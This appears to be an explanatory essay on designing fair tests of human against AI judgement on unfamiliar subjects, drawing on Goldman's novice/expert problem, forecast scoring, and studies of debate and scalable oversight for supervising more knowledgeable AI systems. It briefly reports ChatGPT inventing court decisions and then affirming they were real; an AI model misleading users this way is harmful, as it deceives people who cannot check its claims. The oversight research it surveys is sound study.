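# How to test human against AI judgement on subjects neither knows

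## What is being compared, and the terms needed

A test of human against AI judgement compares how well a person and a language model decide questions in a field where neither has training. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by processing very large collections of it; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The comparison matters in practice because a funder unsure which of two experiments will work, or a patient unsure which of two disagreeing doctors is right, could ask either a sensible neighbour or a chatbot. The methods for comparing human and AI judgement come mostly from the philosophy of expert testimony and the scoring of forecasts.

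An imaginary test uses 40 pairs of research proposals in plant virology. Each proposal predicts a definite experimental result. Laboratories carry out all 80 experiments, and in every pair one prediction holds and the other fails. A language model and a schoolteacher who has never studied viruses both read the pairs. For each pair, each of them predicts which proposal will succeed and gives the probability that this choice is right. The teacher chooses correctly in 24 pairs and the model in 28.

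The teacher and the model are the *judges*, and each pair is a *question*. The researcher who chooses the pairs and scores the picks is the *test-maker*. The record of which proposals succeeded is the *answer key*.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a real test much like this one, called *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation). A model wrote research proposals on AI safety, and researchers in that field scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. The 92 pairs on which their preferences were clearest became the questions. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, while the model Claude Fable 5 matched their preferences 60% of the time. The humans in this test were experts, and the answer key records their preferences because nobody had carried out the proposals. The same format could be used with untrained judges,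 but the 17-point gap can't be assumed to apply to them, because an untrained person might have scored above or below 60%.

### Who lacks the expertise

The test-maker wants to study how the teacher judges a subject without knowing it. If the teacher turns out to have a botany degree, 24 correct picks no longer measure that. Researchers call the measured performance of a defined group of people, on the same questions as the model, a *human baseline*. How they define the group matters because they can't learn much about teachers from virologists' scores.

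The model's ignorance is much harder to establish, because its training text probably included virology papers and possibly the results of some of these experiments.

The test-maker may also know no more virology than the teacher does. Such a test-maker cannot tell whether a pair is too easy because one proposal contradicts a textbook, spot a mistake in the key, or say whether a judge's stated reasons make sense. They can still score the test if a layperson can recognize the outcome, such as whether the infected plants died. If there will never be an outcome, the test-maker has to use a substitute, called a *proxy key*, such as the agreed opinion of experts.

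Even without a key, comparing the two sets of picks gives a little information. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who disagree cannot both be perfect, whereas two who agree completely might have any score. Suppose the teacher and the model disagree on 14 of the 40 pairs. Exactly one of them is wrong each time, so they made 14 errors between them on those pairs. At least one of them therefore made seven or more errors and cannot have scored above 33. The 26 agreements rule out nothing, since both judges could be right on all of them or none. The key is needed to find that the model was right on nine of the disagreements and the teacher on five, and that both were right on 19 of the agreements.

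### Goldman's problem

Philosophers have thought for some time about how an outsider can choose between specialists. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, named this the novice/two-experts problem. A novice, in his sense, either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to use them. A virologist can measure a colleague's claims against her own views of the subject, but the novice has no such yardstick and must judge the specialists by other signs. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

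1. The arguments the specialists give. A novice can rarely check the premises, but can notice that one specialist answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing.
2. Agreement from other specialists.
3. Appraisals by people able to assess expertise, including degrees and other credentials.
4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.
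5. Track record, meaning how often each specialist has been right before.

Agreement looks like the easiest of these to use, and Goldman shows with a short piece of probability why a head count can mislead. Let H be the claim that a proposal will succeed, and let X and Y be two specialists who both believe H. The weight of X's belief is the ratio

P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false).

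Adding Y multiplies this by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H | X does, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, H false).

If X endorses 80% of the proposals that succeed and 40% of those that fail, the first ratio is 2, and a novice who began at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or 67%. If Y is just as good and reaches a view independently, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. But if Y follows X equally often whether H is true or false, the second ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 67%, however many such followers there are. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the general principle that Goldman draws from this and holds that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation is still correct whenever its condition holds, but it doesn't show how often real specialists follow one another in this way.

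Goldman thinks track record may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice who cannot judge claims in the field seems unable to tell which past claims were right. Goldman answers by distinguishing *esoteric* statements, whose truth only specialists can determine, from *exoteric* ones, which outsiders can check. A statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric later. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone standing in the street there will know. The test-maker in the virology example also relies on time passing, and learns which answers were right once the plants live or die.

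Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that applying these criteria properly takes expertise that the novice lacks. A well-coached debater will outshine a genuine expert. Judging whether a consensus is independent enough requires knowing how much scientists in that field should defer to each other. In long-running disputes, each side has people with excellent credentials and accuses the other of bias. Even the track record can be disputed, as with the costs and benefits of lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Levy thinks the criteria help people extend trust they already have to new sources, but fail people who don't know whom to trust.

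Levy's best cases are public controversies, and in some of them interested parties work to confuse outsiders. Forty proposals with results due next year are a less adversarial setting, so his objection is somewhat weaker there. The objection can also be tested. If untrained judges who saw only the five kinds of evidence picked the right side of real specialist disputes at a rate well above chance, that would count against Levy, at least in those fields.

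A model can receive all five kinds of evidence, since each can be put into words, but it may not use them. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short scenarios in which two sources contradict each other and one has the better record. They asked each model which source had been more reliable and, separately, which account it supported. Then they swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, yet the swap moved its choices by 0.0 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and its choices reversed completely. GPT-5.4's choices moved by only 6.3 points when the records were swapped, but by 70.2 points when the researchers varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. That second change moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point.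 These choices had no right answer, so the figures measure reliance, not accuracy, but they show that a model can see a track record without relying on it.

The arguments themselves pose a similar difficulty. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, planted impossible statistics in workplace discussions among four disagreeing sources. In one, an analyst gave a customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400 with a margin-of-error interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a rate of 75%, the correct interval would be about 3.5 points wide. When asked to review that claim alone, six models named the exact flaw in at least 95% of cases, though they mostly missed a subtler flaw in a marketing example. In the four-way discussion, impossible figures added about 74% as much to a source's influence as valid figures did. Telling the models to check the numbers made some of them more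 suspicious, but of valid statistics too. People have similar weaknesses. Pradhan and Goley cite an earlier finding that meaningless equations make research look better to non-experts.

### Judgement and recall

Goldman's account of expertise also helps define what such a test should measure. He holds that an expert has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to questions nobody has asked before. *Recall* is retrieving an answer from those beliefs, while *judgement* is working out an answer that the judge does not already hold.

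If the model has read the paper reporting that the experiment in pair 17 succeeded, its correct pick is recall, and is not evidence of how well it would judge next year's proposals. The same is true of a teacher who heard about the result on the radio. A judge without specialist knowledge can still use general knowledge, such as the fact that ambitious experiments fail more often than modest ones, and any clues in the proposals about their writers. A test of judgement between non-specialists measures how well they use both.

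### Scoring the answers

*Accuracy* is the share of questions a judge gets right. The teacher's accuracy is 60% (24 of 40) and the model's is 70% (28 of 40). The *chance level* is the accuracy that blind guessing would give on average, here 50%, because each question has two possible answers. Goldman points out that lucky guesses can pass for knowledge on yes/no questions, but are unlikely to when a doctor must choose among tens of thousands of medicines. Pairs are easy to set and score, but a judge who knows nothing still gets about 20 of the 40 right.

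Accuracy takes no account of confidence. A judge shows good *calibration* when stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right, so that of all the picks given a 70% probability, about 70% succeed. The *Brier score* combines the two qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the judge gave to its pick on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if that pick was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, regardless of the outcomes.

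Suppose the model says 90% for every pick and the teacher says 60%:

- Model: (28 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9²) ÷ 40 = (0.28 + 9.72) ÷ 40 = 0.25
- Teacher: (24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) ÷ 40 = (3.84 + 5.76) ÷ 40 = 0.24

The model got more pairs right than the teacher, but it was so overconfident that it scored no better on this measure than someone who answers 50% every time. If it had said 70% throughout, its score would have been 0.21, well ahead of the teacher's. Which judge did better therefore depends on whether the test-maker cares only about the picks or also about how far to rely on them. The test-maker should decide this before seeing any answers.

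### Why the comparison matters now

People already consult models on subjects where they cannot check the answers. Pradhan and Goley describe models that summarise conflicting evidence and inform decisions in medicine and finance. Users of these models are in the novice's position, and the model is one more source they have to assess.

Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that the usual ways of assessing a source work badly on a chatbot. A person who writes like a physicist generally knows some physics, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. Asking the chatbot to confirm its answer adds little. Magnus gives the example of two lawyers whom a judge fined for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said they were. Another common method, which Magnus calls "calibration" (not in the statistical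 sense), is to test a source on a topic one knows and then trust it on a neighbouring one. He found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well but got a closely related, obscure thesis flatly wrong. His examples come from 2023 models, and today's models make fewer such errors. But users are no better able to notice the errors that remain, and good performance on familiar topics is still weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar ones, so the remedy is to test on unfamiliar topics directly.

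Forethought's opinion piece *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) gives another reason to start with questions of judgement. People building technology usually get quick feedback when something is wrong, while those working on forecasting, policy and strategy get much less. A poor adviser in those areas, human or AI, can go undetected for years.

### Four choices that decide fairness

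The test-maker's choices determine whether a score of 24 against 28 is a fair result. The first is the number of questions, because a lead of four pairs in 40 may be due to luck alone.

The timing of outcomes matters just as much, because the model may have read any results the laboratories published before the judges answered. Neither judge can have seen results that come afterwards, but the test-maker has to wait for them.

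A test-maker also has to decide whether to collect reasons, and in a form that someone can check. Two judges can reach the same verdict in very different ways, and a test that records only verdicts will miss the difference. Researchers writing in Scientific American had leading models rate the reliability of news headlines and explain their ratings. Even where the models' verdicts resembled those of human participants, their justifications reflected patterns in language, while the people considered outside facts, earlier events and experience.

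The last step is to interpret the result. One model, under one set of instructions, made 28 correct picks on 40 pairs in plant virology, and one schoolteacher made 24. How far either number applies to other models, people or fields depends on how the test-maker chose the ones tested.

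## Making sure neither judge knows the subject

In the virology example, only the schoolteacher is a layperson, because the model has probably read much of what people have written about viruses.

A model may know a subject well even when few people do. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Before getting any help, people recruited online picked the true statement between 41% and 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Five commercial models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, picked it 84% to 93% of the time, and even Gemma-3-4B, a very small open model, reached 72%. The researchers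 had balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the topic. A random sample of the public might have scored higher, but it would have needed to score much higher to match the models.

Two kinds of knowledge can compromise the test. A judge may remember the answer, or may know enough about the field, such as how plant viruses spread and which laboratory methods tend to fail, to reason as a specialist would. Test-makers can rule out remembered answers by asking about experiments that have no results yet. Ruling out knowledge of the field is much harder, and researchers have tried three main ways of doing it.

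### Recruiting people from other fields

Rein and colleagues used outsiders to check GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from outside the field tried to answer the questions with unrestricted use of the web, spending more than 30 minutes on each on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders got 34% right, while people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that these experts later recognised as flawed.

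The outsiders' 34% is only nine points above the 25% expected from blind guessing on four options. If a judge knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. A score of 34% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and 65% to knowing 53%. The outsiders scored this low even after half an hour with a search engine, which is good evidence that they didn't know the field. They were still experienced researchers, and a schoolteacher might have done worse.

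GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA, is less suitable as a human baseline. It consists of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Choosing questions because certain people failed them guarantees that those people will score poorly on the questions that remain. Suppose three people guess at random on every four-option question, and the test-maker keeps only the questions that at least two of them missed. The three will average about 17% on those questions, while a model that also guesses at random will score 25% and appear to beat them. To get a fair baseline on a filtered set, the test-maker has to test new people.

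Test-makers can recruit human judges from outside the subject, such as chemists to answer questions about physics, but this doesn't work for an AI model, because the same model was trained on the literature of both fields.

Outsiders also have a fixed role in *sandwiching*. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) first put it into practice in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts who lack some of the knowledge a task needs work with a model that has more of that knowledge but is unreliable, and experts assess the result at the end. The aim is to find out whether the non-experts can get correct answers out of the model without the experts' help. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an existing answer key. They used 100 exam questions from many subjects and 100 questions about short stories, and participants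 had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Five people worked on each set. With the model's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

Those figures leave out two of the ten participants. On the exam questions, one person scored 84% unaided while the other four averaged 57%. On the stories, one scored 89% while the other four averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues dropped both high scorers because a person who outperforms the model cannot play the part of the non-expert. That suited their purpose, but in a comparison of human and AI judgement it would distort the result by lowering the human baseline. With all five people included in each task, the unaided averages would be about 62% and 57%. The remaining participants also had some relevant knowledge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025),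 in *Confirmation bias*, concluded from a reanalysis that knowledge the participants had and the model lacked had probably contributed to the good results. If the test-maker wants to exclude people who know too much, they should set the rule before the test and base it on a separate set of questions.

### Hiding the decisive material

A test-maker can ask about a text that no judge has been allowed to read, instead of looking for judges who don't know a subject. Researchers developed this method to study *debate*, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers, and a judge who cannot check the facts decides between them.

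In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. They kept only questions that most people had missed after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had answered correctly with unlimited time. The debaters, mostly members of a university debating team, read the story. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the arguments and short quotations that the software certified as genuine. On average, the judge saw 3.5% of the story. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, so nothing learned in one debate could help in another. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

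All of those judges were human. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people and models choose between two answers to the same 47 questions of this kind, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters. They recruited and trained 30 people, then kept the 21 who gave good explanations and agreed best with the others, avoiding selection by accuracy. The best model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo.

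| Judge | Question only | One adviser | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Human judges were 12 points ahead of AI judges both after a debate and when the judges saw only the question. Both groups gained 28 points from the debate. The humans' lead may therefore have come from guessing better, perhaps from the wording of the questions or a sense of how stories usually go, rather than from weighing arguments better. Because people can't come fresh to a question they have already thought about, Khan and colleagues had to use 24 different questions for the human question-only run, so the comparison is only approximate.

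Another comparison in the same data avoids that problem. When a single adviser replaced the debate, the people's scores fell by 10 points and the model's by 22. Here the people do seem to have judged better, because they were harder to mislead when nobody argued the other side.

Khan and colleagues also measured how much of the possible improvement a judge achieved:

(score with help − score with question only) ÷ (score with whole story − score with question only)

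For GPT-4-Turbo this comes to (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or 62%. The same calculation gives 97% for the people, but it uses a ceiling of 89%, which comes from earlier readers of a somewhat larger set of questions and is probably too low. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% for their own selection, which would lower the people's figure to 86%. On this measure the people made better use of the debates, though they gained no more points. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4-Turbo, so these results don't show who would win today, but the design and its controls are still useful.

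Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the method to nine tasks with 128 questions each, using models in place of human judges. In three tasks, including one that used GPQA questions with an article explaining the answer, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than unaided on these three tasks, but debate made little or no difference on the others. Kenton and colleagues also note that for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the article may be unnecessary. A judge can sometimes answer a question about the real world without the article, so hiding it does not ensure that the judge doesn't know the answer. Stories work better because nobody can deduce from general knowledge what an invented character did.

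When material is hidden from the judge, the judge depends on whoever reveals it. Khan and colleagues read the debates in which people chose wrongly and found that the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations in 67% of them, while the judge had missed something in only 25%. If people and model read the same transcripts, this handicap is the same for both and the comparison is still valid, but neither score measures the judge alone. When Khan and colleagues removed the certified quotations and left only arguments, model judges did worse, because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

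### Using invented or very recent material

A test-maker could also invent the subject. In the virology test, both judges might receive one page of rules about a fictional family of viruses: the viruses are carried by beetles, infect only plants that already have a second virus, and die above 30 degrees. Each pair of proposals would concern experiments on these viruses, and the rules would determine the outcomes. No paper would contain the answers, and the teacher and the model would have read the same amount about the subject.

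Questions like these tend to turn into logic puzzles. PrOntoQA, one of the tasks Kenton and colleagues used, consists of machine-made reasoning problems, and we can learn little from a high score on it about how well a judge weighs uncertain evidence. If the test-maker makes the rules vaguer to restore uncertainty, real knowledge of viruses becomes useful again. A test-maker who doesn't know the field would also struggle to write rules that are plausible, consistent and free of giveaways.

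Invented material stays unknown only until somebody publishes it. Michael and colleagues warn that their stories are in the public domain and so probably appear in GPT-4's training text. This didn't affect their study, because GPT-4 served only as a debater and had full access to the stories, but it could spoil a test with model judges. In Khan and colleagues' question-only run, GPT-4-Turbo scored 48%, no better than guessing, so any memory of the stories was not helping it. A later model might remember more, so testers have to repeat the check for each one.

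Very recent material is easier to produce. The test-maker asks about experiments that finish after the model's training, or proposals that nobody has carried out, like those in *TASTE*. The model can't have read the answers, but it can still use what it has read about the field. If the questions are about next year's plant virus experiments, it has an advantage over the teacher, who knows nothing about plant viruses.

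### Telling a model what to believe

Telling a model to be a layperson looks like an attractive shortcut. Carro and colleagues tried something close to this. In the instructions before the conversation, they gave each model judge a true or false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed, and then asked it about specific claims.

Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 91.4% of the time with the true belief and 13.1% of the time with the false one. The average is 52.3%, almost exactly what an ignorant judge would score and close to the human figures in the same study. Yet neither version of the model was answering without information, since one scored far above chance and the other far below it. A judge who knows nothing gets about half right on each kind of question. An average near chance can hide two strong and opposite beliefs, so the test-maker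 has to look at the groups separately.

It is also unclear whether the model believed what it had been told. Carro and colleagues told it to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that these instructions may have conflicted, and that some of their results may therefore reflect how the model follows instructions. With open models, they also tried altering the internal activity directly, both alone and with prompts. Under the strongest combination, the models' answers fit the intended belief 79% of the time. All of these methods replace what the model knows with a role. They may be useful for studying how judges with false beliefs respond to arguments, but they are a poor substitute for a subject the model hasn't encountered.

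### Checking that the judges are ignorant

Whichever method the test-maker uses, two checks can show how well it worked. In a *closed-book pretest*, both judges answer questions before they receive any material, with no web access or other tools. A *control run* repeats the test without the supporting material, as in the question-only column of the table above.

In the virology test, the pretest could be 20 four-option questions from a textbook. If the teacher gets 6 right and the model 19, the model knows the field. For the control run, the judges see only the titles of the two proposals in each pair. Suppose the teacher picks correctly in 20 of the 40 pairs and the model in 27, and that with the full proposals they scored 24 and 28. The model led by seven pairs on titles alone and by only four with the full proposals, so its win in the main test can't be credited to better reading of the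 proposals. The control run doesn't show why the model did better on titles. It may have remembered results, reasoned from its knowledge of the field, or noticed that modest titles tend to go with successful experiments.

A fair rule is to drop any pair on which either judge, seeing only the titles, gives one proposal a probability above 65%, whether or not that proposal succeeded. Dropping only the pairs that the model got right from the titles would leave those it guessed wrong, and handicap it in the main test. Michael and colleagues recorded similar probabilities before their debates. They fell between 35% and 65% in 97% of debates, and between 45% and 55% in 91%.

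People can know a little more than they think, so the control run should record their choices as well as their confidence. Michael and colleagues' judges rated the questions a toss-up, but when Khan and colleagues asked people to choose answers to similar questions without a story or debate, 60% of the choices were right.

Pretesting people is awkward because they remember the pretest when they take the main test, whereas a model can take the two in separate sessions with no memory of the first. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people for probabilities before and after a conversation with a model. This shows how far each person's estimate moved, but someone who has already committed to an answer may look for reasons to keep it, which is the confirmation bias in the paper's title. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by using different questions for the control run, but then could not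 compare the two runs question by question. A compromise is to give the control run to a second group of similar people, using the same questions.

Recent debate studies record participants' judgements before the debate as part of the main experiment. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people because they held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, and compared their first and final judgements of factual claims. Carro and colleagues also asked participants for an answer before the debate. Their participants started at 41% and reached 58% after a debate, which would look like a weak result without the starting figure.

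Asking people whether they are experts does not replace any of this. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared people and models at deciding whether "they" in Reddit comments refers to a group, one particular person, or an unspecified person, as in "any expert worth their salt". Of the 73 participants, 41 were online workers who had declared a background in "English language" on the recruitment platform Prolific, and 25 were online workers who had not. The self-declared experts were right 68.5% of the time and the non-experts 69.0%. The other seven participants were local students whom Hartmann had chosen for their good work in linguistics classes. They scored 80.8%, although nearly all of them spoke English as a second language and none of the online workers did. With so few students, the gap between the students and the online workers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104).

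Hartmann's explanation is that people did not realise the label "English language" meant linguistics. Alternatively, the task may need little knowledge of linguistics beyond the 250-word explanation that everyone received. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, but a ten-minute linguistics quiz beforehand could have. In a test of non-experts, people who do not tick the expert box may still know the subject, as Bowman and colleagues found with two of their ten.

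### Is an ignorant model worth testing?

A patient who asks a chatbot which doctor is right wants it to use all the medicine it has read. Removing that knowledge seems to produce a machine nobody would consult. Kenton and colleagues similarly call the judge's position in the hidden-story studies artificial. They expect the real differences between people and advanced AI systems to include reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, as well as access to a document. Khan and colleagues list the same limitation in their own work.

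Whether the complaint is right depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to show which judge is more useful, the complaint is right. The model should keep its knowledge of the field, and the test should exclude only answers the model may have read. The person should have whatever they would have in practice, including a search engine, so GPQA's outsiders are a better human baseline than people without one. A model that wins because it has read ten thousand papers on plant viruses has won fairly, but the result should not be called a comparison of two non-experts.

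A test of *judgement* also has to use a field neither judge knows. Otherwise a high score could come from what the model has read, from reasoning or from both, and it gives little idea of how the model would do on a subject its training barely covered. Hidden stories are the best available method. They are not perfectly neutral, since a model has read far more fiction than any person, but the question-only run shows how much that helps.

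People and models both reason with what they know, so a test cannot fully separate their judgement from their knowledge. Testing them on hidden material removes only the specialised knowledge that one of them has and leaves both with their general knowledge.

The more serious difficulty is that results from one kind of test may not carry over to the other. In Khan and colleagues' study, where the model had no access to the answers, debate raised its accuracy from 48% to 76%. In Carro and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 with no assigned belief was 85% accurate before debates and 79% accurate after them, a fall that just missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies used different models, subjects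 and debaters, and only Khan and colleagues' debaters had certified quotations. Until someone tests it, a model's skill at judging arguments about unfamiliar stories is weak evidence of how it will handle a dispute in virology, where its training covered much of the literature and may already bias it towards one side.

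## Giving the person and the model the same task

In the virology test, the schoolteacher might read a page of instructions, practise on two sample pairs and spend an afternoon on the 40 real ones. The model might receive one sentence telling it to choose a proposal and reply with a single letter. If the teacher then scores higher, the reason may be better judgement or only more favourable test conditions. Every score is affected by *elicitation*, which is the instructions, tools, time and number of attempts a test-maker uses to obtain an answer.

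Many published comparisons handle this badly. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to make a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, then applied it to 115 existing baselines. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models, even though claims of "super-human" performance often rely on them.

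*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, has items that also suit non-expert judges. They cover the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Resources matter especially for laypeople, because a layperson with a search engine is a different baseline from one without. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' spring 2025 reports with the standard. The reports gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few details were in none of them.

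### Performance and competence

A low score is good evidence of missing ability only after the tester has ruled out obstacles such as an awkward way of answering. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies an old distinction from linguistics to machines. *Competence* is what a system knows or is able to do, and *performance* is how it behaves on a particular occasion. The paper takes an example from psychologists' comparisons of infants with adults. Babies know that things fall, and they stare longer, as if surprised, at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. They still keep dropping their favourite toys because they lack the motor control to show what they know.

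Removing the obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one among people and taught it sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Lampinen found a clear case of unequal treatment in research on language models. Lakretz and colleagues had reported that people beat models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recount in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen. The original result therefore doesn't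 show that people have a better grasp of grammar. Examples may help less with a task like choosing between research proposals, where no simple rule gives the answer.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that models scored lower on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar judgements when the method of asking was more demanding. The drop was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data, so a needlessly demanding test handicaps a small model more than a leading one.

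Comparisons between people and models are still sometimes uneven. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of people getting instructions, practice and attention checks while models get only the question. It also warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls a related bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Test-makers can avoid this bias by measuring real people on the same questions.

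Some researchers deny that the distinction between competence and performance applies to models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir's view that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so any failure is a failure of competence. The paper itself suggests looking for competence in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words, and for performance in what it writes when prompted. This dispute matters little to a patient choosing between a neighbour and a chatbot, who sees only the answer. But Lampinen's result does matter to the patient, because it means the same chatbot may answer well or badly depending on how someone asks.

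### Preparing the judges

A fair comparison starts with giving the person and the model the same instructions. In *GAIN* (2026), a test of when to follow or depart from a norm, people read instructions identical to the model's prompt, though they answered by clicking a button and the model answered in structured text. The usual shortcut is to brief the people fully and give the model only a bare question, which favours the people. Refining the prompt over many trials without testing the human instructions on anyone favours the model.

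A test-maker can check how much a prompt's wording matters by changing it. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared a default prompt with one that told the model to describe pictures more as people do. The researchers adjusted the second prompt in simulations between models before using it with human partners. If the model and people still perform differently after such a change, the difference is less likely to be due to style.

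A person and a model can receive the same instructions and still face different tasks. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people played a graphical game while the models played a text version with matching instructions. The virology proposals avoid this problem if both judges read the same plain text, with no diagrams that only one of them can see.

The person and the model also need equal practice. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave each person two practice items and then a single real question, to prevent fatigue and learning. A teacher who judges 40 pairs will get used to the format and later get tired, while a model that sees each pair in a new session does neither. The fairest arrangement gives both judges the same sample pairs and no feedback during the test, because feedback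 after every pair would favour the teacher if the model started afresh each time. It also lets the teacher take breaks, since a single long sitting would favour the model.

### Time and tools

The sentence study showed people one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each, and gave them five seconds to answer. These limits make sense for research on how people process sentences, but they would handicap people in a test of considered judgement. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biological skills, allowed people up to five hours for each challenge.

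Most tests of laypeople are much quicker. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared lay participants with GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive AI assistants. The participants averaged 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes each. On GPQA Diamond, they answered 38% of questions correctly and the model 68%. The non-specialists in the original GPQA study spent over ten times as long on each question, so these results may not show what a determined layperson can do.

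A model's nearest equivalent to time is the amount of text it may produce while working out an answer, so giving it the same number of minutes as a person would mean little. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* limited some models to a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem when allowed a little reasoning and solve it when allowed more. A test therefore favours the person if it restricts the model to a one-letter reply, and the model if it rushes the person. Generous limits for both avoid the problem, as long as the test-maker records how much time or text each judge used.

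Rules on tools vary widely. Xu and colleagues let people search the internet and consult AI, provided they didn't rely on it exclusively. A human baseline collected this way partly measures AI. *ABC-Bench* allowed ordinary websites but no AI, and asked freelance workers to record their screens. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), which used school mathematics problems, allowed calculators, disabled copying and pasting, and warned people that it would reject anyone who used AI. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) gave people no tools because its models had none.

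Any of these rules can be fair if the model works under the same one. A common shortcut is to let the model run code while people have no notepad, which favours the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, acknowledges this difference in one experiment. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model built its own software for each game, while the people had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

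### Pay and attention

Unlike a model, a person may need payment to concentrate on the fortieth pair. *CaTS-Bench* favoured the model by using unpaid student volunteers for a questionnaire that took three to six minutes. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* paid a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer. *M3-BENCH* (2026) planned hourly pay for ten to twelve hours of work, and lists the lack of a performance bonus as a limitation.

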